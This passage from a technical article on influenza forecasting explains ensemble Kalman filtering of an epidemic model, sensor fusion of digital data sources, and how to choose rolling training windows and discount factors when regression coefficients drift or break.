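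Their model divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N-S-I}{L} - \frac{\beta(t)\,S I}{N} - \alpha, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta(t)\,S I}{N} - \frac{I}{D} + \alpha$$

Immunity lasts for an average time $L$, after which people become susceptible again. Infectiousness lasts for an average time $D$, and $\alpha$ is a small constant number of infections brought in by travelers. The transmission rate $\beta(t)$ equals $R_0(t)/D$, and humidity enters through

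$$R_0(t) = R_{0\min} + (R_{0\max} - R_{0\min})\,e^{-180\,q(t)}$$

where $q$ is the mass of water vapor per unit mass of air. In perfectly dry air, $R_0$ is at its maximum. At 10 grams of vapor per kilogram, it is only 17% of the way up from the minimum to the maximum.

The filter estimates the two state variables, $S$ and $I$, and the four parameters $L$, $D$, $R_{0\max}$ and $R_{0\min}$. Each run starts in the autumn with random values from broad ranges, such as 2 to 7 days for $D$ and 1.3 to 4 for $R_{0\max}$. Every week, the program advances all runs by seven days and corrects the new infections in each run using that week's observation. It then uses the covariances to correct the number of susceptible people and the four parameters. To forecast, it lets the runs continue to the end of the season without further corrections and records the week in which each one peaks. Because the weekly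 correction also changes the parameters, the assimilation itself refits the model.

Shaman and Karspeck first tested the system on past flu seasons in New York City, from 2003 to 2008. The review *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast* reports that the system used 250 runs and could generally predict the timing of the peak about seven weeks ahead. The spread of the runs also indicated how much to rely on a forecast.

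In the winter of 2012–13, the researchers made real-time flu forecasts for 108 US cities. According to UCAR's *Predicting flu season* (2013), the forecasts predicted the peak correctly for 60% of the cities weeks in advance. Over the season, the share of forecasts within a week of the true peak rose from 19% to 74%, although many of the later forecasts were for peaks that had already passed.

The observations for this system came from Google Flu Trends, which overestimated influenza that winter. The researchers multiplied its estimates by the share of laboratory samples that tested positive for influenza, which removes other viruses but does not correct Google's error. On 11 January 2013, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013) wrote in *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* that some of their predicted peaks already looked wrong. They suspected that a severe strain was causing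 a larger share of infected people to see a doctor. In the first five weeks of 2013, the regional figures derived from Flu Trends averaged 2.2 times those derived from CDC data. In 17 of the 108 cities, the season's estimated infections exceeded the model's entire population, which the model cannot reproduce with any parameters.

When the researchers repeated the regional forecasts with CDC data, between 60% and 90% were accurate in any given week. With Flu Trends data, accuracy fell from 85% in late November to 47% in late January. The filter could not discount the bad data because its observation variance was set by a rule of thumb, as a constant plus an amount that rose with recent flu levels. The Flu Trends estimates were too high week after week, and a variance accounts only for random scatter.

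Later versions still needed human help. For the 2016–17 season, Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, used 300 runs and added a nowcast from search data to the end of the CDC series, to give the filter a figure for the week CDC had not yet published. In some regions the outbreak was so large that the model ran out of susceptible people, and the researchers had to add more by hand. The approach has still spread well beyond influenza. *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza* lists applications including West Nile virus, dengue, Ebola and antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

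### Does the choice of filter matter?

The ensemble filters that Shaman and Karspeck considered assume that unmeasured quantities are linearly related to observations, which is not quite true of an epidemic. Particle filters, which run thousands of simulations and weight each one by how well it matches the data, avoid this assumption. *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza* (Yang, Karspeck and Shaman, 2014) tested three filters of each kind on the same humidity-driven model, with data from seven flu seasons in 115 cities.

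All six filters predicted the peak week about equally accurately. The particle filters did slightly better for peaks one to five weeks ahead, and the ensemble filters for peaks that had already passed. The filters differed more in how well they reproduced the past course of an epidemic. Two of the particle filters did worse at this when an outbreak had several peaks, probably because they go through the whole series many times to find parameters that suit all of it, and it is hard to produce two waves with a single set. The other four filters revise the parameters every week, but their closer fit to the past gave them no clear advantage in predicting the peak.

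### Sensor fusion, for when there is no agreed model

Farrow wanted to use a Kalman filter for nowcasting, but found many competing models of influenza and no standard one to run forward. The solution was to drop the special role of the forecast. If the variance of the previous estimate is infinite, it has no weight in the update, and the filter reduces to a weighted average of the current inputs. Farrow calls these inputs sensors. For sensors $z_i$ with independent errors and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the average and its variance are

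$$\hat x = \frac{\sum_i z_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

A statistical forecast can then be treated as one more sensor. With a forecast of 3.0 (variance 0.4) and a measurement of 4.0 (variance 0.1), the weighted average is (7.5 + 40)/12.5 = 3.8 and its variance is 0.08, the same as in the Kalman update above.

The full version is

$$\hat x = (H^\top R^{-1} H)^{-1} H^\top R^{-1} z$$

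where $z$ contains all the sensor readings and $\hat x$ the flu levels in all the states. $R$ is now a table of error covariances, and the matrix $H$ relates each sensor to the places it covers. A regional sensor, for example, measures the population-weighted average of several states. The covariances keep the formula from counting the same information twice. If two sensors each have a variance of 0.1, their average has a variance of 0.05 when their errors are independent but 0.075 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

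Farrow's eight sources include Google searches, Twitter, Wikipedia page views, visits to the CDC's website and volunteers' forecasts. Before fusing them, Farrow uses a regression to convert each into an estimate of ILI. The regression halves the weight of past data every year, favors data from the same time of year, and reduces the influence of the newest weeks because the CDC may still revise them. A week from a year ago therefore has a weight of about 0.50, last week 0.39, and a week from half a year ago less than 0.04.

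In a retrospective test of 252 weeks from 2011 to 2016, the national nowcast had an RMSE of 0.25 points against CDC's final figures. It had a lower RMSE than each of the eight sources in the weeks when that source was available. CDC's first published figure, which comes out days after the nowcast, had an RMSE of 0.15. The variances were again the weak point, because with as many as 308 inputs and far fewer weeks of data, Farrow had to set part of $R$ by a rule of thumb. Leaving out Twitter made the national nowcast more accurate, and Farrow concludes that the method had relied on it too heavily.

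### What the refitting papers cite

Santillana and colleagues introduced their search model in 2014 as "inspired by data-assimilation techniques", and credited machine learning and artificial intelligence in the same sentence. For data assimilation, they cite *Data assimilation in meteorology and oceanography* (1991), a review of more than a hundred pages by Ghil and Malanotte-Rizzoli, and *Data assimilation and its applications* (2000), a two-page article by Wang, Zou and Zhu. They name no specific technique, and their equation has no forecast variance, observation variance or gain. Santillana later told McLaughlin, in *5 Q’s for Mauricio Santillana, Assistant Professor at Harvard Medical School*, that the borrowed ideas came from weather forecasting systems that "continuously learn from observations as they become available".

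In *Cloud-based Electronic Health Records for Real-time, Region-specific Influenza Surveillance* (2016), Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues describe ARES, a model that estimates regional influenza-like illness from doctors' electronic records and the two latest official figures. They refit it every week and trace this "dynamic recalibration" to data assimilation in industrial and financial forecasting, as well as in weather forecasting. The weather reference is again Ghil and Malanotte-Rizzoli. For industry and finance, they cite only a 2007 paper by Burkom and colleagues, *Automated time series forecasting for biosurveillance*, which is about monitoring disease, so the citation is poor evidence that the method came directly from finance.

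Data assimilation does not require refitting a regression. *Forecasting the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Using Wikipedia* (Hickmann, Fairchild and colleagues, 2015) used an ensemble Kalman method to adjust the starting conditions and parameters of a transmission model as new data came in. To fill the reporting delay, it estimated current ILI from views of five Wikipedia articles and the previous week's ILI, using a regression whose coefficients were fitted to historical data and then kept fixed. The forecast ranges contained most of the observed values up to the peak of the season, but not the long tail after it, when a second type of influenza was circulating. Santillana and colleagues, by contrast, refitted their regression but did not use a transmission model.

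### Treating the coefficients as the state

The resemblance between refitting and filtering is nevertheless more than a metaphor. The state in a Kalman filter can be any changing quantity, including a regression coefficient. For a model with one slope, $b$, this gives

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t\,b_t + e_t$$

where $w_t$ is the drift in the slope since the previous week, with variance $Q$, and $e_t$ is the noise in the official figure, with variance $\sigma^2$. When a new figure arrives, the filter corrects the slope by a fraction of the error in the estimate:

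$$\hat b_t = \hat b_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - x_t\hat b_{t-1}), \qquad K_t = \frac{x_t\,(P_{t-1}+Q)}{x_t^2\,(P_{t-1}+Q) + \sigma^2}$$

Here $P_{t-1}$ is the variance of the previous slope estimate. If there is no drift, so that $Q = 0$, the update rearranges into two running sums:

$$\frac{1}{P_t} = \frac{1}{P_{t-1}} + \frac{x_t^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\hat b_t}{P_t} = \frac{\hat b_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}} + \frac{x_t\,y_t}{\sigma^2}$$

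Suppose that the filter starts from a vague prior, meaning an initial variance so large that $1/P_0$ is practically zero. Dividing the second sum by the first then gives

$$\hat b_t = \frac{\sum_{s\le t} x_s\,y_s}{\sum_{s\le t} x_s^2}$$

which is the least-squares slope for all past data. The same holds for several coefficients, with matrices in place of the single numbers. Refitting by least squares on an expanding window therefore gives exactly the same result as a Kalman filter for coefficients that never change.

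The earlier example of a changed search habit confirms this. The search index stayed at 40, while ILI was 4.0% for ten weeks and then fell to 2.4%. When the week 11 figure arrives, it is 1.6 points below the model's estimate. Because it is the eleventh observation, it moves the estimate by one eleventh of that difference, to 3.85%. The estimate is still 1.45 points too high, which matches the expanding window's error in week 13. The gain keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

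To keep the gain from shrinking, a modeler can divide $P_{t-1}$ by a discount factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1 before each update, instead of adding $Q$. The first sum becomes $1/P_t = \lambda/P_{t-1} + x_t^2/\sigma^2$, and the second changes in the same way. Each older observation then loses weight by a factor of $\lambda$ per week:

$$\hat b_t = \frac{\sum_{s\le t} \lambda^{t-s}\,x_s\,y_s}{\sum_{s\le t} \lambda^{t-s}\,x_s^2}$$

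This is exponentially weighted least squares. The yearly halving in Farrow's regressions corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.987. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and a long stable history, the 1.6-point overestimate in the example would fall to 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 points as the first four new figures arrived. The four-week rolling window gave 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

A filter with an explicit drift variance also shows what a given discount implies. If $x$ is constant, the share of each error that goes into the next estimate settles at a value $k$ for which

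$$\frac{x^2 Q}{\sigma^2} = \frac{k^2}{1-k}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0.75$ gives a share of 0.25, which is right if the variance of the weekly drift, measured in ILI, is one twelfth of the variance of the noise. If the variance of the drift is much smaller, the model will mostly follow noise.

### What a rolling LASSO lacks

ARGO, with its 104-week window and LASSO penalty, resembles a Kalman filter less than either version of least squares does. Its window gives full weight to a figure that is 104 weeks old and none to one that is 105 weeks old. No fixed drift variance produces such a sudden cutoff, because old data lose their value gradually under steady drift.

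The LASSO penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, whereas a Kalman filter starts from last week's coefficients and moves them only as far as the new figure justifies. The LASSO is also refitted from scratch every week, so its coefficients resemble last week's only because the two fits share almost all their data.

A rolling LASSO has no dynamical model, meaning no equation for how the coefficients change or how infection spreads. ARGO's autoregressive terms partly make up for this. They act as a simple statistical forecast of the flu level, which the formula combines with current searches much as a filter combines a forecast with an observation. Farrow notes that sensor fusion and multiple regression are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions, including that the weights add up to one. Suppose that past forecasts had an error variance of 0.4 and past search-based readings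 had one of 0.1, with independent errors. A regression on enough past weeks would minimize the squared error by giving the readings a weight of 0.8, which equals the Kalman gain, without anyone having to specify the variances.

However, the regression finds only one set of weights for the whole window. In a week of heavy news coverage, someone running a filter could raise the variance of the search data from 0.1 to 1.6, which would lower the gain from 0.8 to 0.2 before the estimate came out. A LASSO has no such input, so its weights can change only after official figures have revealed the errors. The penalty strength $\lambda$ selected by cross-validation cannot replace that input because it applies to the coefficients and does not measure the uncertainty of a forecast or an observation.

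The two methods also solve different problems. Data assimilation in weather forecasting estimates the state of the atmosphere, using a relation between state and instrument readings that is largely known from physics. The refitted flu models re-estimate each week how searches relate to illness, using the illness levels that CDC publishes a week or two late. A standard Kalman filter takes this relation as given, in the matrix $H$. Weekly refitting more closely resembles the statistical correction of finished weather forecasts, which some forecasters re-estimate from recent weeks.

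"Inspired by" is therefore a fair description of what the refitting papers took from weather forecasting, but the weekly LASSO is not itself data assimilation. The two share the regular use of each new observation. The Kalman filter's optimality depends on a model and variances that the LASSO does not have, so neither that optimality nor the success of weather forecasting is evidence that refitting every week makes flu estimates more accurate.

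## The rolling window in finance and surveillance, and how much past to keep

Economists and financial forecasters re-estimated regressions on a moving window of recent data because the relationships they study keep changing. They were doing this long before anyone did it for flu, and disease surveillance researchers adopted some of their methods in the 2000s. A forecaster who refits every week must still choose how much past data to use, and keeping too little can reduce accuracy as much as keeping too much.

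### Rolling regressions and discounting

Regressing stock returns on dividends over eighty years of data gives a precise coefficient, but it is an average over everything that changed in those years. A rolling regression uses only the latest years. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) lists examples from several fields. Goyal and Welch used rolling regressions to test whether dividend ratios predict stock returns, and Swanson to test whether the money supply predicts income. Molodtsova and Papell forecast exchange rates from ten years of monthly data (120 observations), and Stock and Watson forecast inflation from ten years of quarterly data (40 observations). According to Inoue and colleagues, forecasters usually choose the window length arbitrarily or from experience, although the results are often sensitive to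 it.

Discounting keeps every observation but gives the older ones less weight. Its best-known form is exponential smoothing, which Holt proposed in 1957 and Brown in 1959, according to Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*. The forecaster keeps a running level $m_t$ and moves it part of the way towards each new figure:

$$m_t = \alpha\,y_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

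The update has the same form as in a Kalman filter with a constant gain, and the weights on older observations decline in the same way.

Rolling regression is the cruder of the two methods. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) mentions its nickname, the "poor man's time varying coefficient regression model". The forecaster doesn't specify how the coefficients change, and fits each window separately, although consecutive windows share all but one of their observations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) adds that one window length has to suit every coefficient, and that the procedure doesn't measure how much the coefficients really vary. It illustrates the problem with simulated data in which the true slope is known. A window of 40 observations gives erratic estimates, and one of 160 gives smooth estimates that lag behind changes in the true slope. A window of 80 is the least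 bad of the three lengths tried.

In real data, a very short window can hurt forecasts more than a very long one. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compares window lengths for inflation and for realized volatility, a measure of how much prices moved. The inflation forecasts improved strongly when the window grew from 60 to 120 observations. For volatility, 125 observations were too few, but every length from 250 to 1,000 did about as well as an expanding window, which keeps all past data.

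### From finance to disease surveillance

For the link to industry and finance, Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues cited a study from a group around Howard Burkom at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The group's own account supports that link better than the citation does. In *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms*, Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2008) say that they adapted methods from fields including financial forecasting, where they report that a general form of exponential smoothing is widely used.

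ESSENCE monitors daily counts of clinic visits for early signs of an outbreak. To detect an unusual count, it needs an estimate of the usual count, which shifts for reasons unrelated to disease. For example, counts can jump overnight when a hospital joins the network or a clinic changes how it codes diagnoses.

Burkom, Murphy and Shmueli (2007), in *Automated Time Series Forecasting for Biosurveillance*, compared three ways of forecasting such counts on 16 real data streams:

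| Method | Median error, averaged over the 16 streams |
|---|---|
| Fixed regression on a long baseline | 16.5% |
| Adaptive regression on a shorter, sliding baseline | 11.6% |
| Holt-Winters smoothing | 9.7% |

Burkom and colleagues explain in a conference abstract of the same study that the streams came from three sources and had weekly and seasonal patterns, and that the forecasts were for one and seven days ahead. The fixed regression did worst because the data had changed since its baseline period.

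The adaptive regression's error is 30% lower than the fixed one's, but refitting may not explain all of the difference, because the two models also had baselines of different lengths. The table uses medians, which a few very bad days barely affect. The root mean squared error gave a less clear result because large misses by all three methods on a few public holidays dominated the score.

Holt-Winters smoothing, the most accurate method by this measure, extends exponential smoothing to three quantities: a level $m$, a trend $b$ and a factor $c$ for each day of the week. In the version that the group described in 2008, the updates are

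$$m_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{c_{t-7}} + (1-\alpha)(m_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta\,(m_t - m_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{m_{t-1}} + (1-\gamma)\,c_{t-7}$$

and the forecast for $k$ days ahead, up to a week, is $(m_t + k\,b_t)\,c_{t-7+k}$. Each quantity has its own rate of forgetting. For the busiest data streams, Burkom and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.30$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. At these rates an observation loses half its influence on the level in about two days, but takes more than 13 weeks to lose half its influence on the weekday pattern. A single sliding baseline has to use the same memory for both, which may be part of the reason why the adaptive regression did worse.

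The rates stay the same from day to day, so this method updates a state and does not refit coefficients. Its weekday factors, however, serve much the same purpose as the weekday coefficients in a refitted regression.

The group also tried exponentially weighted least squares with a discount factor of 28/29 (0.9655), which corresponds to a memory of about four weeks. On nine streams of daily counts, its typical error averaged 14%, compared with 17% for the method that CDC's national monitoring system was using, and was lower on every stream.

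These results apply only partly to flu nowcasting. A clinic's count is available the next day, whereas an official flu figure takes a week or two, so an adaptive method can respond to a change much sooner with clinic counts. ESSENCE also has a different purpose, which is to detect departures from normal. A baseline that adapts too quickly will treat the start of an outbreak as normal, so one of ESSENCE's algorithms leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the current day, and ESSENCE's regression replaces extreme past values with less extreme ones before fitting. A flu nowcasting model needs the extreme weeks in the data it is fitted to.

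### The best window for a drifting coefficient

The trade-off behind every choice of window is easiest to see with a single coefficient that drifts at random. Let each official figure be the coefficient plus noise, with the coefficient taking a small random step every week:

$$y_s = b_s + e_s, \qquad b_s = b_{s-1} + v_s$$

The noise $e_s$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the steps $v_s$ have variance $Q$. In week $t$, the forecaster estimates $b_t$ by averaging the latest $L$ available figures, the newest of which is $d$ weeks old. The error of this average has three independent sources.

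The noise in the $L$ figures partly cancels, leaving a variance of $\sigma^2/L$. The coefficient has also taken $d$ steps since the last training week, and these add $Qd$ to the variance.

The remaining part comes from drift within the window. The last step before the window ends affects only the final week, so it is missing from $L-1$ of the $L$ figures, and the average lacks a fraction $(L-1)/L$ of it. Of the step before that, the average lacks $(L-2)/L$, and so on. The variances add up to

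$$Q\,\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + (L-1)^2}{L^2} = Q\,\frac{(L-1)(2L-1)}{6L} \approx \frac{QL}{3}$$

Altogether, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\text{MSE}(L) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{L} + \frac{QL}{3} + Qd$$

A longer window reduces the noise term and increases the drift term. Setting the derivative with respect to $L$ to zero gives the best length:

$$L^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{3}{Q}}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $Q = 0.01$ and a delay of two weeks, the best window is about 17 weeks:

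| Window | Noise, $\sigma^2/L$ | Drift in the window, $QL/3$ | Drift since, $Qd$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.283 |
| 17 weeks | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.135 |
| 104 weeks | 0.010 | 0.347 | 0.020 | 0.376 |

The four-week window has twice the error of the best one because it fits noise. The two-year window has almost three times the error because much of its data reflects old values of the coefficient. The length need not be exact, since halving or doubling the best one raises the error only from 0.135 to 0.164.

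No window removes the last term, because the training data do not include changes in the coefficient since the newest official figure. More frequent refitting cannot recover those changes either. Only faster reporting or another source of information about them would help.

These are errors in the coefficient. Forecast errors measured against the next official figure also include that figure's own noise, which has a variance of 1 and which no method can predict. Adding this variance gives totals of 1.28, 1.14 and 1.38, and the RMSE of the two-year window is only about 10% above the lowest. Real comparisons of windows can therefore show small differences in forecast error even when the estimated coefficients are far apart.

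The two-year window looks poor here because of the assumed drift. A weekly variance of $Q = 0.01$ means the coefficient typically moves by one standard deviation of the noise over two years. A 104-week window would be best if $Q$ were about 0.0003, which is a typical movement of 0.17 standard deviations over two years.

More coefficients also favor a longer window. In an ordinary regression with $p$ coefficients, the noise term becomes about $p\sigma^2/L$. If the relation as a whole drifts no faster than before, the best window grows by a factor of $\sqrt{p}$. With 15 coefficients, it would be 67 weeks instead of 17. ARGO's two-year window is therefore not obviously too long, although we can't calculate the right length from this formula without knowing the drift.

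Exponential weights suit this kind of drift better than any window. Pesaran and colleagues show that they are very nearly the best weights for a randomly drifting level when the series is long. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $Q = 0.01$, the best discount factor is 0.905, so a figure loses half its weight in about seven weeks. The mean squared error is then 0.115, compared with 0.131 for the 17-week window when calculated without the approximation. Both errors include the 0.02 from the delay. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, also derived that exponential weighting has the smallest error for a level subject to random changes, followed by rolling regression and then by averaging forecasts from different windows. They found no clear ranking for changes that were not random.

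If the coefficient moves steadily in one direction, old data do more harm because the steps no longer cancel. When the coefficient rises by the same amount every week, the window's average lags behind it by an amount proportional to $L$, and the squared error grows with $L^2$. Inoue and colleagues study coefficients that follow a smooth curve over the whole sample. The best window then grows with the two-thirds power of the sample size, so a sample eight times as long needs a window four times as long. They note that this rule is of little practical use because it leaves a constant unknown.

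### After a sudden break

When a search engine redesigns its results page, the data change suddenly rather than drift. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that even a forecaster who knows the exact date of a break can do better by keeping some of the data from before it. The older data bias the estimate but also make it less noisy, and soon after a break the noise can be the bigger problem.

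Suppose that the level of a series jumps by $J$ standard deviations of the noise. If a forecaster averages $n_2$ weeks from after the break and $n_1$ from before it, the mean squared error of the estimated level, in units of the noise variance, is

$$J^2\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The table applies this to a series of 100 weeks that broke five weeks ago.

| Training data | Error after a small break, $J = 0.5$ | Error after a large break, $J = 2$ |
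|---|---|---|
| The 5 new weeks | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The 5 new weeks and 3 old ones | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| All 100 weeks, equally weighted | 0.24 | 3.62 |
| All 100 weeks, with the best weights | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The last row uses the weights that Pesaran and colleagues derived, with one value for weeks before the break and another for weeks after it. For the small break, an old week gets about a twenty-fifth of the weight of a new one, but there are so many old weeks that together they make up 43% of the estimate. For the large break, their share falls to 5%.

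Data from before a break are therefore most useful when the break is small and recent. Pesaran and Timmermann prove this for regressions too, and add that the older data are more useful if the series became noisier at the break.

In practice, forecasters know neither the date nor the size of a break, and small breaks are hard to locate. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 and 200 observations, with 5,000 runs for each design. When a break came after observation 25 of 100, a standard test put it at observation 16 on average if it was fairly small, and at observation 24 if it was large. This largely explains which methods did well:

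- After a large break, it paid to estimate the date first and then either drop the older data or limit the search for a window accordingly.
- After a small break, it was better not to look for the date at all. A forecaster could choose the window that had recently forecast best, or average the forecasts from many windows. In one design these methods did almost as well as methods that were given the true date.
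- With no break, using all the data was best, but methods that guarded against a break of unknown date cost only two or three percent in accuracy.

They also estimated the size of the break and used it to calculate the ideal share of old data to keep. This was usually slightly worse than dropping the old data, because errors in the estimated date and size made the calculation inaccurate.

Pesaran and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data when they used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates to forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. Forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The best results came from weights that average over all possible break dates, treating each as equally likely. Their theory also suggests that it is generally more important to get the date of a break right than its size.

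### Letting recent errors choose the memory

A forecaster can avoid assumptions about drift and breaks by letting past performance decide. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, work with forecasts that are weighted averages of earlier values, with one number controlling how quickly the weights decline. For exponential weights that number is the discount factor $\lambda$. The program replays past forecasts with different values of $\lambda$ and picks the one with the smallest mean squared error:

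$$\hat\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\big(y_s - \hat y_{s}(\lambda)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat y_s(\lambda)$ is the forecast that $\lambda$ would have produced from data before period $s$, and $n$ is the number of forecasts replayed. The chosen $\lambda$ is near 1, which gives a long memory, if the series has been stable, and smaller if its level has been moving. Giraitis and colleagues prove that with enough data this choice does as well as the best fixed value, whether the level is constant, trending, wandering or recently broken, and report that it also performed well on 97 US economic series.

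In one of their simulations, the level was constant but the noise was persistent, so an unusually high value tended to be followed by another. A rolling window did no better than the average of all past data. Exponential weights cut the mean squared error by a third because they put the most weight on the newest value, which contains most of the information about the next one. A short memory can therefore improve the forecast even when the process behind the series has not changed, so a small $\hat\lambda$ does not prove drift.

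The researchers have since released software that separates the two effects. As Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios explain in *Adaptive forecasting*, it chooses $\lambda$ anew for each forecast, by default from the latest 50 periods, and then fits an autoregressive model to the remaining errors. ARGO's autoregressive terms handle persistence in a similar way, but its window stays at 104 weeks regardless of recent errors.

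For regressions with predictors, Inoue and colleagues choose the window whose forecast comes closest to a reference forecast. To make the reference forecast, they fit a longer stretch of data, letting every coefficient follow a straight-line trend, and use the coefficients' values at the end. In tests on US data, this method tended to improve on conventional choices, more for output growth than for inflation, where the coefficients seem to have changed less. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) adapts the method to models that first condense many series into a few common factors. In these models, the window affects the estimated factors as well as the coefficients, and both contribute to the forecast error.

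All these methods need enough past errors to compare. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that comparing over too short a period makes the ranking mostly chance, while comparing over too long a period favors whatever worked in the distant past. Choosing the period is harder for flu than for most economic series. A comparison over the latest 25 weeks might end in September and consist almost entirely of weeks with little flu, which are probably not much help in choosing the right window for January.

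### Forty days against four years of weather

Weather forecasters have tested the preference for recent data on a large scale. Computer forecasts of temperature have systematic errors, for example because the model's terrain is higher or lower than the real station. Forecasters correct them with a regression, which they often re-estimate every day. The usual form, introduced by Gneiting and colleagues in 2005, assumes that the temperature follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

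$$\mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,m, \qquad \log\sigma = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,s$$

Here $m$ is the average of an ensemble of forecasts and $s$ is their spread. Gneiting and colleagues found that a sliding training window of 30 to 45 days worked best. Accuracy improved substantially as the window grew to 30 days and declined slowly beyond 45, presumably because a longer window includes days from a different season.

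Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, questioned whether a short window is the best answer to that problem. They compared four ways of training the correction for forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead at 15 stations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, five each in plains, foothills and mountains.

| Scheme | Training data | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Latest 40 days | Every day |
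| Regularized window | Latest 40 days, moving only one step from yesterday's coefficients | Every day |
| Extended window | Latest 40 days, plus 81 days around the same date in earlier years, up to four years back | Every day |
| Seasonal model | Four years, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the year | Once |

The extended window and the seasonal model were 3 to 5% more accurate in the median than the sliding window, as measured by a score for the whole forecast distribution. The seasonal model did this without refitting during the one- or two-year test periods, while the sliding window was refitted with new data every day.

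Lang and colleagues also chose their data to include a change in the weather model. On 8 March 2016, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts switched to a finer grid, which altered the height of the terrain in the model. In one test, the seasonal model was trained only on data from before the switch and used to correct forecasts made entirely after it. The sliding window contained only data from after the switch within just 40 days. The methods trained on several years of data were still better in the plains and foothills, but in the mountains they did no better than the sliding window. They regained their advantage there in a later test, in which the training data included some time on both sides of the switch.

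Variance explains much of this. Forty days is a small sample for estimating four coefficients, especially since weather often persists for days and neighboring days therefore provide partly the same information. The sliding window's coefficients fluctuated strongly, and their peaks differed from year to year. Using several years of data reduced the error from these fluctuations by more than it increased the error from bias.

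The mountain results also fit Pesaran and Timmermann's finding that data from before a break remain useful when the break is small but can do enough harm to offset their benefit when it is large. A finer grid probably changes the model's terrain little in flat country and a great deal in the Alps.

Season also matters. The data in a 40-day window are on average about 20 days old, so in spring the window corrects today's forecast with errors typical of late winter. Data centered on the same date in earlier years have no such lag. When Gneiting and colleagues lengthened their window, they added both older data and data from other seasons. Lang and colleagues separated the two effects and found that data from earlier years can be worth keeping if they come from the same season as the forecast. Giraitis and colleagues suggest that in economics, too, data from an earlier period with similar monetary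 policy may be more relevant than newer data from a period with a different policy.

The study covers only one variable, one model change and one sliding-window length. Lang and colleagues deliberately used typical settings without fine-tuning, and they caution that other model changes could give a different result. For flu, the study is a good argument against very short windows, since a year has only 52 weekly figures and a single epidemic season. A 26-week window ending in early December would contain no winter peak. The study is weaker evidence for keeping all past data, because the relation between searches and illness can change far more than the weather model's errors did here. The year Flu Trends failed, when its estimates reached more than twice the official level, looks more like the mountain stations than those on the plains.

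### Keeping a long memory and still adapting

Seasonal terms let a model learn from several years without assuming that January and July are alike. In a weekly flu regression, the slope could follow a yearly cycle:

$$b(t) = b_0 + b_1\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{52}\right) + b_2\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{52}\right)$$

This replaces one coefficient with three, but every past year helps to estimate them, and the program can still refit all three each week. Farrow's flu regressions reach a similar result by giving more weight to data from the same time of year. Seasonal terms are useful only if the pattern repeats. Burkom and colleagues left them out of ESSENCE because many data streams had too short a history and because, even in longer ones, changes in coding, information systems and behavior made last year's pattern unreliable.

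Shrinkage is the other common approach. The forecaster fits the recent data but adds a penalty for moving away from a long-run estimate:

$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{recent}} (y_s - b\,x_s)^2 + \kappa\,(b - b_{\text{long}})^2$$

If $x_s$ is always 1, the solution is a weighted average of the recent mean $\bar y$ over $L$ weeks and the long-run estimate:

$$\hat b = \frac{L\,\bar y + \kappa\,b_{\text{long}}}{L + \kappa}$$

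With a long-run level of 4.0, a recent mean of 2.4 over four weeks, and $\kappa = 4$, the estimate is 3.2, halfway between the long-run level and the recent mean. With 12 recent weeks at 2.4, it would be 2.8. This weighting protects the forecast from a few odd weeks, but if the change is permanent, the estimate stays too high until the long-run level moves too.

Shrinking towards yesterday's coefficients avoids that permanent bias, because the target moves with the estimate. The regularized window in the weather study does this roughly, by starting each day from the previous day's coefficients and stopping the fitting program after one step. It improved forecasts slightly in the plains and foothills but made them worse in the mountains. Some coefficients lagged when the seasons changed, and Lang and colleagues suspect that one step a day was too few. The test is therefore better evidence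 about that setting than about shrinkage in general.

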